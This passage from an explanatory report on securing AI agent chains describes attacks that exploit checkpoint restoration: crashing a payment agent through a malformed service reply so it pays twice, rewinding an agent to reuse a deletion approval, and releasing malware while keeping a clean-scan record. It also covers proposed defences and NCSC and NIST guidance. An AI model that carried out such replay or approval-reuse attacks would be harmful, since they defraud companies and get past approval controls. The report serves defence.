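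An attacker can cause the crash on purpose. In one scenario, the payee runs a service that confirms receipts, and the agent contacts it after paying. The service returns a malformed answer that crashes the agent, the software restores the checkpoint, and the agent pays again. Each payment has its own reference, so each looks legitimate in the bank's records.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also allow an approval to be used twice. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who obtains a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, rewinds the agent after the deletion, and uses the same approval to delete another customer's data. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the receiving service checked only whether the approval was genuine, but none succeeded when the service kept its own list of used approvals.

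Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe to Resume?* that a restored system combines old state from the checkpoint, newer state that the checkpoint didn't cover, and the current state of the outside world. That combination may never have existed in a normal run. They demonstrated a double payment on LangGraph, a widely used framework, and made another agent release software containing malware by restoring the infected files while keeping the record of a clean scan. They also tested five frameworks on 347 tasks each and found recovery failures in all the main types of checkpoint system.

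Zheng and colleagues propose a program that records every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restoration, another model would compare each new request with the record. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the program would return the earlier answer without repeating the action. They haven't built it, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker.

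The manufacturer can use a simpler method because it knows in advance what a repeated payment looks like. When an invoice arrives, ordinary software can assign it a permanent payment reference that no agent can change. The payment program then will not use the same reference twice, and duplicate detection covers invoices that the supplier sends again. After any restoration, the program should also query the bank for payments already made and repeat the comparison with the supplier record, which may have changed since the checkpoint.

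*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. It also warns that recovery can restore a revoked permission.

### Guidance for companies

Official guidance supports most of these controls in general terms, but little of it is specific to chains of agents. The NCSC's interim advice, which formal guidance will replace, is to use sandboxing (running agents in a restricted environment), human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC's earlier advice, which the magazine covers in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, is to give agents the minimum access they need for the shortest time. Under that advice, an agent isn't ready for use if the company can't understand, monitor or contain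 its actions.

The US standards institute NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists multi-agent systems as a proposed use case, but NIST has not yet published controls for them. (An executive order of September 2026 requires US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general.) NIST (2026) has also released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December.

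The most relevant American advice on recovery is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which recommends verifying and strengthening containment before restarting agents. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to companies that use them. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover the hidden passage in the manufacturer's invoice. The manufacturer would need its own plan for that case, including who calls the bank and who can suspend the payment agent.
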